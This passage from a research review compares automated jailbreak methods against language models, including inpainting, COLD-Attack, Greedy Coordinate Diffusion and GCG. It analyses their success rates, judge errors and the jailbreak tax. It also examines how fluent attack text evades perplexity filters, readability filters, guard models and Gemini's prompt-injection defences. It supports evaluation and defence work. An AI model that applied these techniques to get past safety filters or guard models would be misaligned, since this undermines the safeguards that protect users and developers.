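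Lüdke and colleagues drew 2,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. A request counted as broken if a judge scored any of the target's responses above 0.5. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, retested the method with 512 prompts per request and a threshold of 0.8. The last three rows below are versions of Llama 3 8B given extra training to resist attacks. "Random edits" means 2,000 copies of the request with scrambled words and characters.

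| Target model | GCG | Random edits | Inpainting | Inpainting, different judge | Inpainting, 2026 retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 70% | 100% | 100% | not reported | 55% |
| Latent adversarial training | 20% | 6% | 98% | 82% | 19% |
| Circuit Breakers | 8% | 77% | 100% | 91% | 29% |
| MixAT | 1% | 2% | 88% | 45% | not tested |

Inpainting's lead on the hardened models is too large for rewording alone to explain, so starting from the response evidently helps. Lüdke and colleagues had a Llama 3 without safety training write 2,000 paraphrases of every request, and these succeeded on 59%, 41% and 20% of requests on the three hardened models.

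The absolute rates are much less certain. The retest used an older diffusion model, LLaDA, but that model did almost as well as the newer one in the original experiments. The drop therefore more likely came from the smaller number of attempts and the stricter threshold.

### How many samples are enough?

Lüdke and colleagues support the method with a short calculation. Let α be the probability that a single draw from the diffusion model works on the target, meaning that its average judge score is at least τ. The probability that at least one of N independent draws works is

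1 − (1 − α)^N

If α is 1%, 300 draws have a 95% chance of producing at least one success, but if α is one in a million, even 2,000 draws have only a 0.2% chance. We therefore need a reason to expect α to be large.

Their answer is that language models learn from much the same text and should largely agree about which prompts go with which responses. To make this precise, they compare both models with a common reference distribution, such as the distribution of text on the internet. The measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. There are two fidelity assumptions:

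- Given the response, the diffusion model's distribution over prompts is within ε₁ of the reference.
- Given any prompt, the target's distribution over responses is within ε₂ of the reference.

Judge scores lie between 0 and 1, so the second assumption means that a prompt's average score on the target differs from its score under the reference by at most ε₂. Any prompt that scores τ + ε₂ under the reference must therefore score at least τ on the target. By the first assumption, the diffusion model draws from this set of prompts almost as often as the reference does:

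α ≥ (reference probability, given the response, of prompts scoring at least τ + ε₂) − ε₁

If that reference probability is 30% and ε₁ is 0.1, α is at least 20%, and ten draws find a working prompt 89% of the time.

The proof is sound, but safety training is designed to break its second assumption. If the reference distribution answers a request 95% of the time and the target refuses it 95% of the time, the distance ε₂ is at least 0.9. With τ at 0.5, a prompt would then need to score at least 1.4 under the reference. The maximum score is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed call the reliance on fidelity the method's principal limitation.

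Lüdke and colleagues reply that the reference could be the safety-trained target itself instead of internet text, which makes ε₂ zero. That is allowed, but ε₁ may then be large, because nothing ensures that the diffusion model resembles a safety-trained target. They also point out that success rates measure the overlap directly, and that attacks on hardened models still succeeded after more attempts. This second reply is better, though it relies on the experiments rather than the theorem.

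Other experiments partly fit the theory. Diffusion models trained on more data generated more successful attacks. Against the model with latent adversarial training, attacks from Dream (580 billion tokens) succeeded on 3% of requests, those from LLaDA (2.3 trillion) on 96%, and those from LLaDA-MoE (20 trillion) on 98%. But Dream began as an ordinary left-to-right model, which may matter more than the amount of data, and the nearly ninefold increase in data from LLaDA to LLaDA-MoE added only two percentage points. Diffusion models tuned to follow instructions were poor at inpainting, apparently because the tuning weakens their ability to infer a prompt from a response. Lüdke and colleagues suggest that developers could limit misuse by releasing only the instruction-tuned versions.

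Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, deliberately widened the gap ε₂ by training target models to refuse inpainted prompts. As the theory predicts, inpainting's success rate fell from 98% to 32% on Llama 3 8B and from 99% to 14% on Qwen2.5-14B. The models also became less helpful on a test of harmless requests that look risky, with compliance falling from 66% to 46% for Llama and from 75% to 46% for Qwen.

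### Dependence on the judge

The formula for N draws also applies to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, it has an 86% chance of flagging at least one of 2,000 harmless responses, and the request will then count as broken. Inpainting doesn't use the judge while writing prompts, so it can't learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, but it can still benefit from them by chance. *VERA* and the GFlowNet can benefit by chance and can also learn to exploit them.

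Lochab and colleagues trained with three different judges and got success rates of 83%, 89% and 94%. They think the judge that gave 94% did best because it was better calibrated. But that judge comes from HarmBench, as does the classifier that determines success in their main tests, so the higher rate may instead reflect similar mistakes by the two. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier limits the method and that real harm depends on social context.

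Limbach and colleagues went further and had a member of their team label flagged responses without knowing which attack or target had produced them. Automated judges overstated success by up to 213%, so in the worst case the reported rate was about three times the corrected one. Even the corrected figure may be too high, because the correction treats the judge's errors as independent. A request with ten flagged responses therefore counts as almost certainly broken even if only half of all flags are right. But if one misleading pattern caused all ten flags, the request may not be broken at all.

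### Collapse onto a few patterns

A variety term doesn't guarantee that an attacker finds every kind of effective prompt. If 100 prompts are equally good and the attacker uses only 50 of them, its score on *VERA*'s objective falls by log 2, or 0.69. Halving every prompt's chance of success would lower the score by the same amount. The penalty for missing half of a target's weaknesses is therefore small, and the attacker gets no feedback from prompts it never writes. *VERA*'s success rate fell from 94.0% to 76.5% without the terms that keep the attacker close to the prior, and Lochab and colleagues attribute the drop to this kind of collapse onto fewer prompts.

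GFlowNets should produce more varied prompts, but *Active Attacks* (2025) reports that once the attacker finds an easy category of harm, its prompts stay in that category even though their wording varies. The paper's own method, which moves from easy to hard attacks, found prompts in 6 of 11 categories. Lee and colleagues had measured variety by the distance between prompt embeddings, which can be large even within one category.

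*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to noisy rewards and the learned constant Z. It compares prompts in pairs, which removes Z. In the three-prompt example, the sailor prompt should be five times as likely as the warm greeting, whatever the total. It also filters out unreliable rewards and adds a term that keeps the attacker from getting stuck on gibberish.

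Inpainting doesn't optimize a reward, so it can't collapse onto a few high-reward prompts. Hu and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.178 between its prompts, lower than for GCG or random edits.

### Loose control over the response

A prompt drawn from the posterior won't necessarily make the target give the chosen response. If all three likelihoods in the table were a million times smaller, the posterior would be the same, but the target would almost never produce "Ahoy there". Long responses are always unlikely, because even the best prompt gives any particular paragraph a tiny probability.

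The prompt can also drift from the original request. "Write the first line of a story about a sailor in Lisbon" fits the Ahoy response quite well, but it is no longer about the weather. Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*, had to filter out prompts that lost their intended meaning this way.

Lüdke and colleagues tried two forms of tighter control. Fixing the beginning of the prompts made them less varied and less successful. Choosing among candidates at each step by the probability that the target model gives the desired response worked no better than spending the same compute on more unguided draws. They defend looser control by arguing that the response's exact words don't matter if a judge finds it harmful, and that the judged harm rises steadily as the model fills in the prompt. This argument is reasonable for someone testing whether a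 model can misbehave at all, but less so for someone who needs a specific output.

### The expense of training

In *JANUS*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) criticise attackers trained by reinforcement learning for needing huge models and a great deal of compute. Their own attack on image generators learns only how to mix two simple distributions, one centred on the original prompt and the other on a version without its explicit words. Its success rate on one Stable Diffusion model was 43.2%, compared with 25.3% for the best earlier method.

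The text methods need less compute than this objection implies. *VERA* trains a small set of added weights on a seven-billion-parameter model. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, Lee and colleagues' first stage took about 42 hours and their second took about two hours, compared with more than five days for REINFORCE. They attacked a different model by rescoring the stored prompts on it and repeating only the second stage.

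*SALSA* samples with even less compute. It compresses successful suffixes into short vectors that follow a normal distribution, so generating a new suffix takes only a random vector and one pass through a decoder. However, training it requires a set of successful suffixes found beforehand.

Inpainting requires no training, and Lüdke and colleagues report that it uses orders of magnitude less computation than competing attacks. However, their figure excludes the target model's own computation, which is substantial when the target has to answer 2,000 prompts per request.

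Limbach and colleagues conclude that some training is worthwhile. They repeatedly train the same kind of diffusion model to prefer prompts that the judge scored higher over lower-scored ones. One run on 60 requests produced an attacker that also worked on 40 requests it had never seen. Against Circuit Breakers, it succeeded on 72% of these unseen requests, compared with 25% for inpainting without this training, and it usually needed fewer than 100 prompts to get close to its best result.

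## Does control over the text weaken the attack?

Fluent prompts are a tiny subset of all prompts of a given length, so a search with unlimited computing time could never reach a lower attack loss by requiring fluency. Real searches stop far short of the minimum, and the requirement can help them by ruling out unpromising texts. Experimental results so far are mixed. A perplexity penalty made GCG much less successful, while a fluency term made the gradient-based red teaming of Wichers and colleagues more successful.

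*COLD-Attack* treats attack success as one of several weighted energy terms. Turbal and colleagues think this is why such methods fail against well-defended models. In their view, *COLD-Attack*, DiffusionAttacker and the genetic AutoDAN use the attack loss as "a heuristic guide rather than a strict constraint". They think a search should continue until the target model produces the target response.

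### Fixed weights and strict requirements

Suppose a search minimises the prompt's negative log probability plus twice the attack loss. For the Lisbon question, one rewording lowers the attack loss by 3 and raises the negative log probability by 3. The total falls by 2 · 3 − 3 = 3, so the search accepts the change. If a developer then adds a system prompt that asks for formal answers, "Ahoy there" becomes harder to elicit. Suppose the same reduction in attack loss now requires a rewording that adds 8 to the negative log probability. The total would rise by 8 − 2 · 3 = 2, so the search rejects the rewording and keeps a natural prompt that doesn't elicit "Ahoy there".

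With a strict limit on the attack loss, like the thresholds in MuCoLa, the search would choose the less natural rewording, because a prompt above the limit doesn't count as a solution. Raising the weight from 2 to 3 would also fix this example, but the same weight applies to every request, and one large enough for the hardest request makes the prompts for easy requests less fluent than they need to be.

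Greedy Coordinate Diffusion, the method of Turbal and colleagues, uses both ideas. In each round it rescales each term to run from 0 to 1 within the batch, then ranks candidates by a weighted sum. Its stopping rule is the strict part, because the search ends only when the target model's most likely continuation begins word for word with the target response, or when time runs out. The two sides therefore differ more about when a search has finished than about what to minimise.

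### COLD-Attack with a system prompt

Guo and colleagues ran their main experiments without system prompts. After a conference accepted the paper, users who had reproduced the attack from its public code told the researchers that system prompts might matter. The researchers then added a test with each model's default system prompt. The table shows judged success with and without this prompt.

| Target model | *COLD-Attack* | AutoDAN (Zhu and colleagues) | Genetic AutoDAN |
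|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 86% → 88% | 84% → 56% | 92% → 92% |
| Mistral | 90% → 64% | 84% → 20% | not reported |
| Llama-2 | 66% → 38% | 68% → 18% | 66% → 32% |

On Llama-2, *COLD-Attack* fell from 33 successes in 50 requests to 19, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Vicuna may have been an exception because its system prompt specifies only helpful, detailed and polite answers, while those for Mistral and Llama-2 also specify safe ones.

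Guo and colleagues explain the drop with plots of the attack loss. GCG makes the loss very low even with a system prompt. *COLD-Attack* leaves it much higher even without a system prompt, because the search also has to lower the other energies. The plots probably understate the difference, since *COLD-Attack* had the easier task and its loss was measured on the soft prompt, which excludes the discretisation gap. Without a system prompt, a moderate attack loss was often enough for the attack to succeed. Guo and colleagues attribute this partly to the lexical energy, which keeps refusal phrases out of the suffix. With a system prompt, far fewer requests succeeded at a moderate loss.

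This explanation fits the data, but the test lacks a GCG success rate with the system prompt, so the plots show only that GCG reached a lower loss. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* has the closest figure elsewhere. GCG succeeded there on 36% of requests against Llama-2-7B with a safety-focused system prompt, about the same as *COLD-Attack*'s 38%. The two experiments used different requests and judges, and *COLD-Attack* had eight attempts per request, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, it gives no sign that a very low attack loss restores the lost success.

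Guo and colleagues tested this more directly by changing only the weight on fluency. Using Llama-2, they tried four weights, the largest a thousand times the smallest, and the success rate fell noticeably as the weight rose. Within this one algorithm, more control over the text weakens the attack. On Mistral, they instead varied the weight on the attack loss by a little over a third, and the judged success rate ranged from 86% to 94%. They call this stable, and the difference is only four requests, but changing the weight so little couldn't have revealed much.

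### The Greedy Coordinate Diffusion benchmark

Turbal and colleagues compared their method with seven alternatives on 48 requests from JailbreakBench, allowing each attack up to an hour. The alternatives included PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request after reading the target model's responses, and TAP, which explores several such rewrites in parallel branches.

Each cell below shows the share of responses that the HarmBench classifier judged successful, followed by the average score from StrongReject, a model that rates from 0 to 1 how fully a response carries out the harmful request.

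| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4% / 0.04 | 4% / 0.12 | 52% / 0.53 | 4% / 0.05 |
| GCG | 0% / 0.01 | 69% / 0.49 | 77% / 0.64 | 4% / 0.04 |
| GBDA | 0% / 0.00 | 8% / 0.09 | 54% / 0.56 | 4% / 0.04 |
| PAIR | 4% / 0.14 | 25% / 0.52 | 42% / 0.50 | 21% / 0.30 |
| TAP | 6% / 0.06 | 33% / 0.51 | 50% / 0.49 | 17% / 0.13 |
| Genetic AutoDAN | 0% / 0.16 | 92% / 0.81 | 96% / 0.81 | 0% / 0.00 |
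| Inpainting | 23% / 0.16 | 85% / 0.43 | 90% / 0.74 | 29% / 0.26 |
| Greedy Coordinate Diffusion | 85% / 0.72 | 98% / 0.78 | 100% / 0.82 | 71% / 0.66 |

The methods differ most clearly in the Llama 3 columns, where the new method leads by more than 40 percentage points. Because its prompts are readable, this lead counts against the idea that readable attacks must be weak. Turbal and colleagues didn't test *COLD-Attack* or the AutoDAN of Zhu and colleagues, so the table doesn't show whether those methods are weak. GBDA is the only method in the table that works on continuous stand-ins for tokens.

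The new method also reached a lower attack loss than GCG, even though its search was largely confined to readable text and GCG's was unrestricted. On Llama-3-8B, the lowest loss averaged 0.073 for the new method and 0.288 for GCG. These are probably averages per token, because a total loss of 0.288 would give the target response a probability of 75%. If so, a 20-token target response would have a probability of about 23% with the new method and 0.3% with GCG.

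Another experiment shows that meeting the strict requirement helps an attack succeed but is neither necessary nor sufficient. On Llama-3-8B, the full method made the target model produce the exact target response for all 48 requests, but the HarmBench classifier judged only 41 of the attacks successful, so 7 met the requirement and still failed. Without the step that fills in the remaining masks before scoring, there were 20 exact matches and 31 judged successes, so at least 11 attacks succeeded without an exact match.

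Turbal and colleagues came close to measuring directly how much fluency weakens the attack. When they ran the search on Llama-3-8B without the perplexity penalty, average perplexity rose from 78 to 949. But they report that version's success rate only against a perplexity filter, which blocks most such prompts. If its success rate without the filter matched the roughly 85% achieved with the penalty, the penalty would have made the prompts readable without weakening the attack.

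### Unequal conditions

GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B was 0% partly because Turbal and colleagues compressed the target models to four bits per weight to save memory. When they ran GCG on the uncompressed Llama-3-8B, it succeeded on 25% of requests. They suspect that compression makes GCG's gradient estimates less accurate. Their own method doesn't use the target model's gradients, so compression should hurt it less, but they don't report its success rate on the uncompressed model.

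The time limit also hurts GCG, as Turbal and colleagues acknowledge. GCG took hours per request in the *COLD-Attack* experiments, though on an older graphics card. Greedy Coordinate Diffusion needed an average of 5 to 37 minutes, depending on the target model. It searches over a prompt of 80 tokens, while GCG normally searches over a suffix of 20. Its diffusion model also receives instructions about the kind of prompt to write, which gives it a better start than a row of filler tokens. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap between 25% and 85%, but they make it hard to attribute the gap's size to one cause.

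The sample in the table is also small, at 48 requests. The new method succeeded against Llama-3-70B on 71% of those requests, but on 83% of all 98 usable ones. For the other three models, the two rates differed by 4 points or less.

### Best of several outputs

Greedy Coordinate Diffusion keeps searching after its first exact match. It generates a full response for each new match, uses a small language model to rate its harmfulness, and collects at least eight candidates. Gemini 2.5 Flash then picks the one that goes to the final judges. The benchmark figure therefore reflects the best of many responses, as does the figure for *COLD-Attack*, which makes eight attempts per request.

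*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier study in which a method that varies a model's sampling settings succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%. These rates are not directly comparable, because the first came from the best of 392 responses and the second from a single response. With 392 tries, even a request that has a 1% chance on each try will succeed at least once about 98% of the time.

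An average over single tries can hide this effect. Suppose one model always answers the same 20% of requests and never answers the rest, and a second model answers every request 20% of the time. With one try per request, both have a success rate of 20%. With 49 tries, the first stays at 20% and the second reaches almost 100%.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw something similar on Llama-2 chat models. More random sampling hardly changed the success rate for single responses, except at the most extreme settings, but greatly raised it for the best of 49 responses. In another test, they sent each plain request to Llama-2-7B 50 times with very random sampling, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on the same requests with about as many attempts, though a different judge scored the responses. A sophisticated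 attack that gets many attempts should at least beat repeating the plain request.

Turbal and colleagues tested how much the final choice of prompt matters. Success on Llama-3-8B ranged from 83% to 92% across five models or rules for choosing, but all five chose from a pool that the small rating model had already screened. The experiment did not measure the success rate of the first prompt to meet the strict requirement, which would have been more informative.

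Turbal and colleagues selected prompts differently for the inpainting baseline. Its code wasn't public, so they took prompts its developers had released, kept the 32 with the lowest attack loss for each request, and had GPT-4o choose one. This gave a 23% success rate on Llama 3 8B, far below the 100% that earlier experiments had found with 2,000 prompts per request and the 55% found with 512. The judges and thresholds also differed, but the spread shows that a success rate means little without the number of attempts.

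### What the judge counts

The measured success rate also depends on the judge's mistakes. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Two attacks with the same α can therefore get different scores if the judge handles their responses differently. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a judge is right 80% of the time about each of two models. Both models have a true success rate of 50%, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The same can happen with two attacks on one model. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that unreadable suffixes may produce more confused responses, which some judges mistake for compliance. This would inflate GCG's scores relative to those of fluent attacks.

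In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, two authors labelled 2,000 responses without knowing which attack or model had produced them. Compared with their labels, the HarmBench classifier missed 18% of real successes and counted 4% of failures as successes. At those error rates, even a perfect attack would score only 82%. Greedy Coordinate Diffusion scored 98% and 100% on two models with the same classifier, so the error rates must have been different for its responses, probably because its selection step favours responses that look harmful to a judge.

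The two judges in the Greedy Coordinate Diffusion benchmark sometimes rank attacks differently. On Qwen2.5-7B, inpainting scores 85% and PAIR 25% with the HarmBench classifier, but PAIR has the higher StrongReject score, 0.52 to 0.43.

Counting refusal phrases is an even less reliable way to measure success. In Guo and colleagues' system-prompt test, *COLD-Attack*'s success on Mistral rose from 92% to 98% by that measure, while judged success fell from 90% to 64%. On Llama-2, Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN scored 76% by phrase matching and *COLD-Attack* scored 70%, but GPT-4 judged only 18% of AutoDAN's attacks successful and 38% of *COLD-Attack*'s.

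In their main experiments, Guo and colleagues also used phrase matching to decide when to stop GCG. They stopped it as soon as the target model's response contained no refusal phrase, which on three of the four models usually happened before the 500th round, but they ran *COLD-Attack* for its full 2,000 steps. GCG thus scored 100% by phrase matching on those three models, but GPT-4 judged only 42% of its attacks on Mistral successful. GCG's attack loss would probably have fallen further had it continued, so these results are a poor guide to what strict minimisation can do.

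### The jailbreak tax

A target model may answer and still give a worse answer than it would have given without the attack. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, named this loss and measured it on harmless questions, where anyone can check the answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, either through a system prompt or through additional training, then attacked the models and marked the answers. The tax is

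(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

Here "before" means the model without the trained or instructed refusals, and "after" covers only questions that the attacked model answered, so refusals don't count towards the tax.

PAIR reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from its normal 94% to about 8%, a tax of 91%. Prompts that contained many example answers usually reduced accuracy only slightly, and telling the models to ignore the refusal instruction did not reduce it at all, so the refusals had not damaged the models' abilities. An attack's success rate was not clearly related to its tax. GCG and TAP, for instance, got answers to mathematics problems about equally often but had very different taxes. The tax was not lower for larger models or higher for harder problems.

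Nikolić and colleagues also tested refusals that a developer had built in. They reworded mathematics problems to sound dangerous, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of them. As a control, they rewrote the same problems to be about unicorns and potions, and kept only those Claude solved in that form. PAIR and TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, but attacks lowered accuracy by up to 26%.

Turbal and colleagues attribute the tax to rewriting, because a model may comply only after the request has lost its original meaning. Control over the text would then weaken the attack, since a paraphrase can drift away from the request, while GCG's suffix leaves it unchanged. This explanation is plausible for PAIR but probably incomplete. Nikolić and colleagues instructed TAP to preserve the core of each question, and it still had one of the highest taxes in mathematics. In one of their examples, the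 attack only added examples before the question, and the model answered 7 when the correct answer was 20. Long or strange text around a question may interfere with a model's answer even if the question is intact.

Nobody has reported the tax for *COLD-Attack* or Greedy Coordinate Diffusion on such checkable questions. Turbal and colleagues use the StrongReject score as a substitute. It is useful for measuring whether a response looks complete and harmful, but such a response can still be wrong. Their method scores highest on three models, while the genetic AutoDAN scores slightly higher on Qwen2.5-7B.

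### Comparisons that count compute

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* comes closest to a comparison at equal compute. It counts the arithmetic operations in each search, but the attacks have their own stopping rules and don't all use the same amount. It makes fluency a strict requirement and attack success the objective, which reverses the usual arrangement. Every run of eight tokens in an attack's text must be likely enough under a model based on counts of neighbouring token pairs.

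Averaged over ten target models, the requirement lowered GCG's success rate from 28% to 24%, the genetic AutoDAN's from 22% to 19%, and that of a random search inside a handwritten template from 89% to 82%. PAIR and BEAST stayed at 13% and 10%. GCG and the random search, which ignore readability by design, still had the highest success rates after adapting to the requirement, though GCG led AutoDAN only narrowly and the random search's template helped it a great deal.

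These losses are small partly because the requirement is loose enough that 99.9% of ordinary text meets it. On Llama-2-7B, the random search's success rate fell from 82% to 63%, and it struggled to exceed 25% under a tighter limit that 95% of ordinary text meets. Tight control therefore weakened the attack much more than mild control did, at least on a model that resists attack well.

Limiting the text also increased computation. In a smaller test on Llama-2-7B, the median search took about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ operations without any limit and 5.2 × 10¹⁶ with the pair-counting limit. Replacing that limit with one on the target model's own perplexity left success at 62% but raised the computation to 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, nearly seven times the amount without a limit.

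The experiments also show that the attack loss alone can be misleading. Against Gemma-7B, the random search quickly made the target response likely, but the model often refused immediately afterwards. The search's success rate on this model was 46%, the lowest of the ten models.

*Claudini* (2026) compared 33 earlier attack methods with new ones that AI agents wrote, using fixed compute and prompt length and no fluency requirement. One task was to make a safety filter label harmful requests as safe. On requests not used in the search, the best earlier method had an attack loss of 0.91 and succeeded 48% of the time, while the best new one had a loss of 0.23 and succeeded 80% of the time. This supports driving the loss down. But the target response in this task was the label itself, so producing it completed the attack. In a chat, the target response is only the opening of an answer, and the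 attack can still fail in the rest.

On a task with random target responses, the strongest algorithm from the main series of agent runs in *Claudini* was built on a method that uses continuous stand-ins for tokens. Working in a continuous space therefore doesn't prevent a search from reaching a very low loss on real tokens. Automatic tuning also cut the loss of a strong earlier method from about 4.0 to 2.5 on unseen targets. *Claudini* warns that comparisons with untuned baselines can make a new attack look better than it is. This may apply to the results of Turbal and colleagues, who ran their baselines with recommended settings.

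### An experiment that could decide it

Neither Turbal and colleagues nor the pair-counting study tested *COLD-Attack*, and *Claudini* set no fluency requirement. A decisive experiment would run each algorithm several times on uncompressed target models with their system prompts, changing only how fluent the prompt has to be. Every run would get the same number of operations and tokens and submit one prompt without help from a judge. The requests could be harmless questions like those Nikolić and colleagues used, so that success would mean a correct answer.

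The comparison should include both the original *COLD-Attack* and a version with the GCG-like choice of final words that Guo and colleagues propose. If the second version recovered the success lost on Llama-2 while its prompts stayed equally fluent, the loss would have come from incomplete minimisation. If success returned only when the fluency requirement was relaxed, the control itself would be the cause.

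The experimenters would then repeat the whole experiment with ten times the compute. If the difference between fluent and unrestricted prompts disappeared, control would only increase the computing time needed. If the difference remained for every algorithm, working fluent prompts of that length would probably be too rare for any of these searches to find.

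## Does fluent text get past filters and transfer to other models?

An attacker who spends extra computation on fluency expects readable prompts to get past filters that catch gibberish and to work on models other than the one used in the search. This second property, transfer, matters because developers keep the weights of most commercial models private, so a search that needs gradients has to run on an open model.

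### What perplexity filters catch

Zhu and colleagues tested *AutoDAN*, their left-to-right search, against a filter that used Vicuna-13B to compute the perplexity of each suffix. They set the threshold at 884, which flagged 10% of more than 20,000 ordinary user prompts. No service could block that many, but it could send them for a further check. The table gives success rates before and after filtering, judged by refusal phrases, on 25 requests that the search had not used.

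| Target model | GCG | GCG with a perplexity penalty | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96.4% → 0% | 86.9% → 21.1% | 88.0% → 88.0% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96.0% → 0% | 87.2% → 69.6% | 89.3% → 89.3% |
| Pythia-12B | 100% → 0% | 94.0% → 78.7% | 95.5% → 95.5% |

The penalised version of GCG did much worse on Vicuna than on the other two models, mostly because only its Vicuna suffixes had an average perplexity above the filter's threshold (1,143, compared with 287 and 484 on the others). AutoDAN's suffixes for Vicuna had an average perplexity of 12. The filter would have had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts to bring their success rate below 60%.

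The median for ordinary prompts was 126, about ten times that of AutoDAN's suffixes, but this difference probably overstates how natural the suffixes were compared with what people type. A suffix's words are easier to predict because they follow a request, while a user's prompt has no text before it. For example, "rain" is much more likely after a question about Lisbon's weather than as the first word of a conversation.

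Later tests gave similar results. Guo and colleagues lowered the perplexity threshold to 60, which would block some plain requests in AdvBench because their perplexity is above 100. Most of *COLD-Attack*'s prompts still passed. In 2026, Turbal and colleagues set their thresholds to flag 10% of 5,000 requests from real chats. The filter stopped every successful attack by GCG and GBDA on all four target models, but none of the successful attacks by the five readable methods. It also blocked two plain requests that Mistral would have answered.

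### Google's tests on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* deals with instructions hidden in material that a model reads for its user, such as a calendar entry. Google tested whether such instructions could make the model send a fictional user's private data to someone else.

Google used three search methods: the rewriting method TAP; Actor-Critic, in which one model writes the hidden instruction and a second suggests improvements; and a beam search. TAP and Actor-Critic produce readable text. With a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless emails, a perplexity filter caught 75% of the beam-search texts written for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69% of those for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but none of the texts from TAP or Actor-Critic.

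BEAST and *Adversarial Decoding* also use beam search, but their text has low perplexity because a language model proposes the next tokens. Beam search alone doesn't ensure fluency, and Google's version had no language model to propose tokens and no fluency term in its score. It added random tokens to a plain instruction and kept those that made the desired action more likely. After "Answer like a", such a search would keep "Exchange" over "sailor" if "Exchange" made that action more likely.

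A 75% detection rate gives less protection than it seems to, because the attacker needs only one text that passes. In Google's tests on Gemini 2.0, which counted only the best text from each search, the best beam-search text succeeded in 98.6% of tests without the filter and 97.8% with it.

Google then repeated the three searches with the filter in place so that they could adapt to it, and two did worse. TAP's best text succeeded 62.4% of the time, compared with 99.8% for its best text from the search without the filter. Google suspects that the filter made the search's feedback less informative without making the model any safer. A developer who ran only the adaptive test would therefore have overestimated the defence.

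### Attack text that is too predictable

A perplexity filter works only if attack text is more surprising than ordinary text. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, tested this on documents that a language model had written to make a question-answering system give vague, useless answers. They measured AUC, here the chance that a random attack document has a higher perplexity than a random ordinary one. It was 0.548 for general questions, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.760 for questions that combine several facts. For financial questions it was 0.197, so the attack documents were usually more predictable than the ordinary ones, and a filter would mainly flag ordinary text.

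Reversing the rule would turn 0.197 into 0.803, but the defender would have to know beforehand which way to set it. In *Adversarial Decoding*'s tests on jailbreak prompts, a threshold that flagged 80% of the method's prompts also flagged 99% of ordinary ones. A reversed filter, which flags suspiciously predictable text, would have caught the other 20% of the attack prompts while flagging only 1% of ordinary ones, at least until attackers began to allow a few less likely words.

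### Asking whether the text is readable

Low perplexity doesn't guarantee that a text makes sense. In "at the end of the day of the week of the year", each word is easy to predict from the ones before it, but the whole phrase makes little sense. *Adversarial Decoding* therefore tests a second kind of filter, which asks GPT-4o to rate a text's readability from 0 to 5. The threshold is again set to catch 80% of the attack texts, and the table shows how many legitimate texts the filter also flagged.

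| Purpose of the attack text | BEAST | Adversarial Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Planting a document in search results | 0% | 63.3% |
| Eliciting a harmful response | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| The same, while passing Llama Guard | 0% | 20.0% |

The GPT-4o readability filter works well against BEAST, whose text is predictable but mostly nonsense. It works badly against *Adversarial Decoding*, which includes a readability rating from Llama 3.1 8B in its score. The two models' ratings were evidently similar enough for the same texts to score well with both. A readability filter also can't catch a clearly written harmful request at any threshold, because it rates the form of a text and not its purpose.

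### Guard models

Guard models are classifiers trained to recognise harmful requests or responses. Guo and colleagues tried one, Llama Guard, on the responses that *COLD-Attack* elicited. They also tested the attack against other defences, namely OpenAI's moderation service, SmoothLLM and RAIN. SmoothLLM makes random character changes to several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the responses. RAIN has the model evaluate its own text as it writes and go back when necessary.

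| Defence | Vicuna | Guanaco | Mistral | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| OpenAI moderation | 86% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| RAIN | 94% | 88% | 80% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM | 76% | 60% | 56% | 66% |
| Llama Guard | 42% | 38% | 32% | 40% |

Llama Guard was the strongest of these in 2024, and the table probably understates its strength. An attack counts as successful in the table if the response contains no refusal phrase, but GPT-4 judged only 66% of the attacks on undefended Llama-2 successful. A good guard should let through harmless responses that merely lack a refusal phrase. If Llama Guard let all of them through, they would account for 26 of the 40 percentage points of attack success that remained.

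Fluency brought no consistent advantage here. GCG's success rates under Llama Guard were 20% to 34%, while those of Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN ranged from 18% on Mistral to 62% on Llama-2. Whether the prompt is gibberish should not affect a guard that reads the response.

Turbal and colleagues used a newer and smaller version, Llama Guard 3-1B, to screen prompts before they reached the target model. Most of the readable attacks failed. The genetic AutoDAN's success rate fell from 92% to 0% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 96% to 2% on Mistral-7B, while inpainting fell from 85% to 27% and from 90% to 21% on the same two models. PAIR reached at most 10% on any model, and TAP at most 15%. Their own method, Greedy Coordinate Diffusion, fell from 85% to 0% on Llama-3-8B when its search did not account for the guard.

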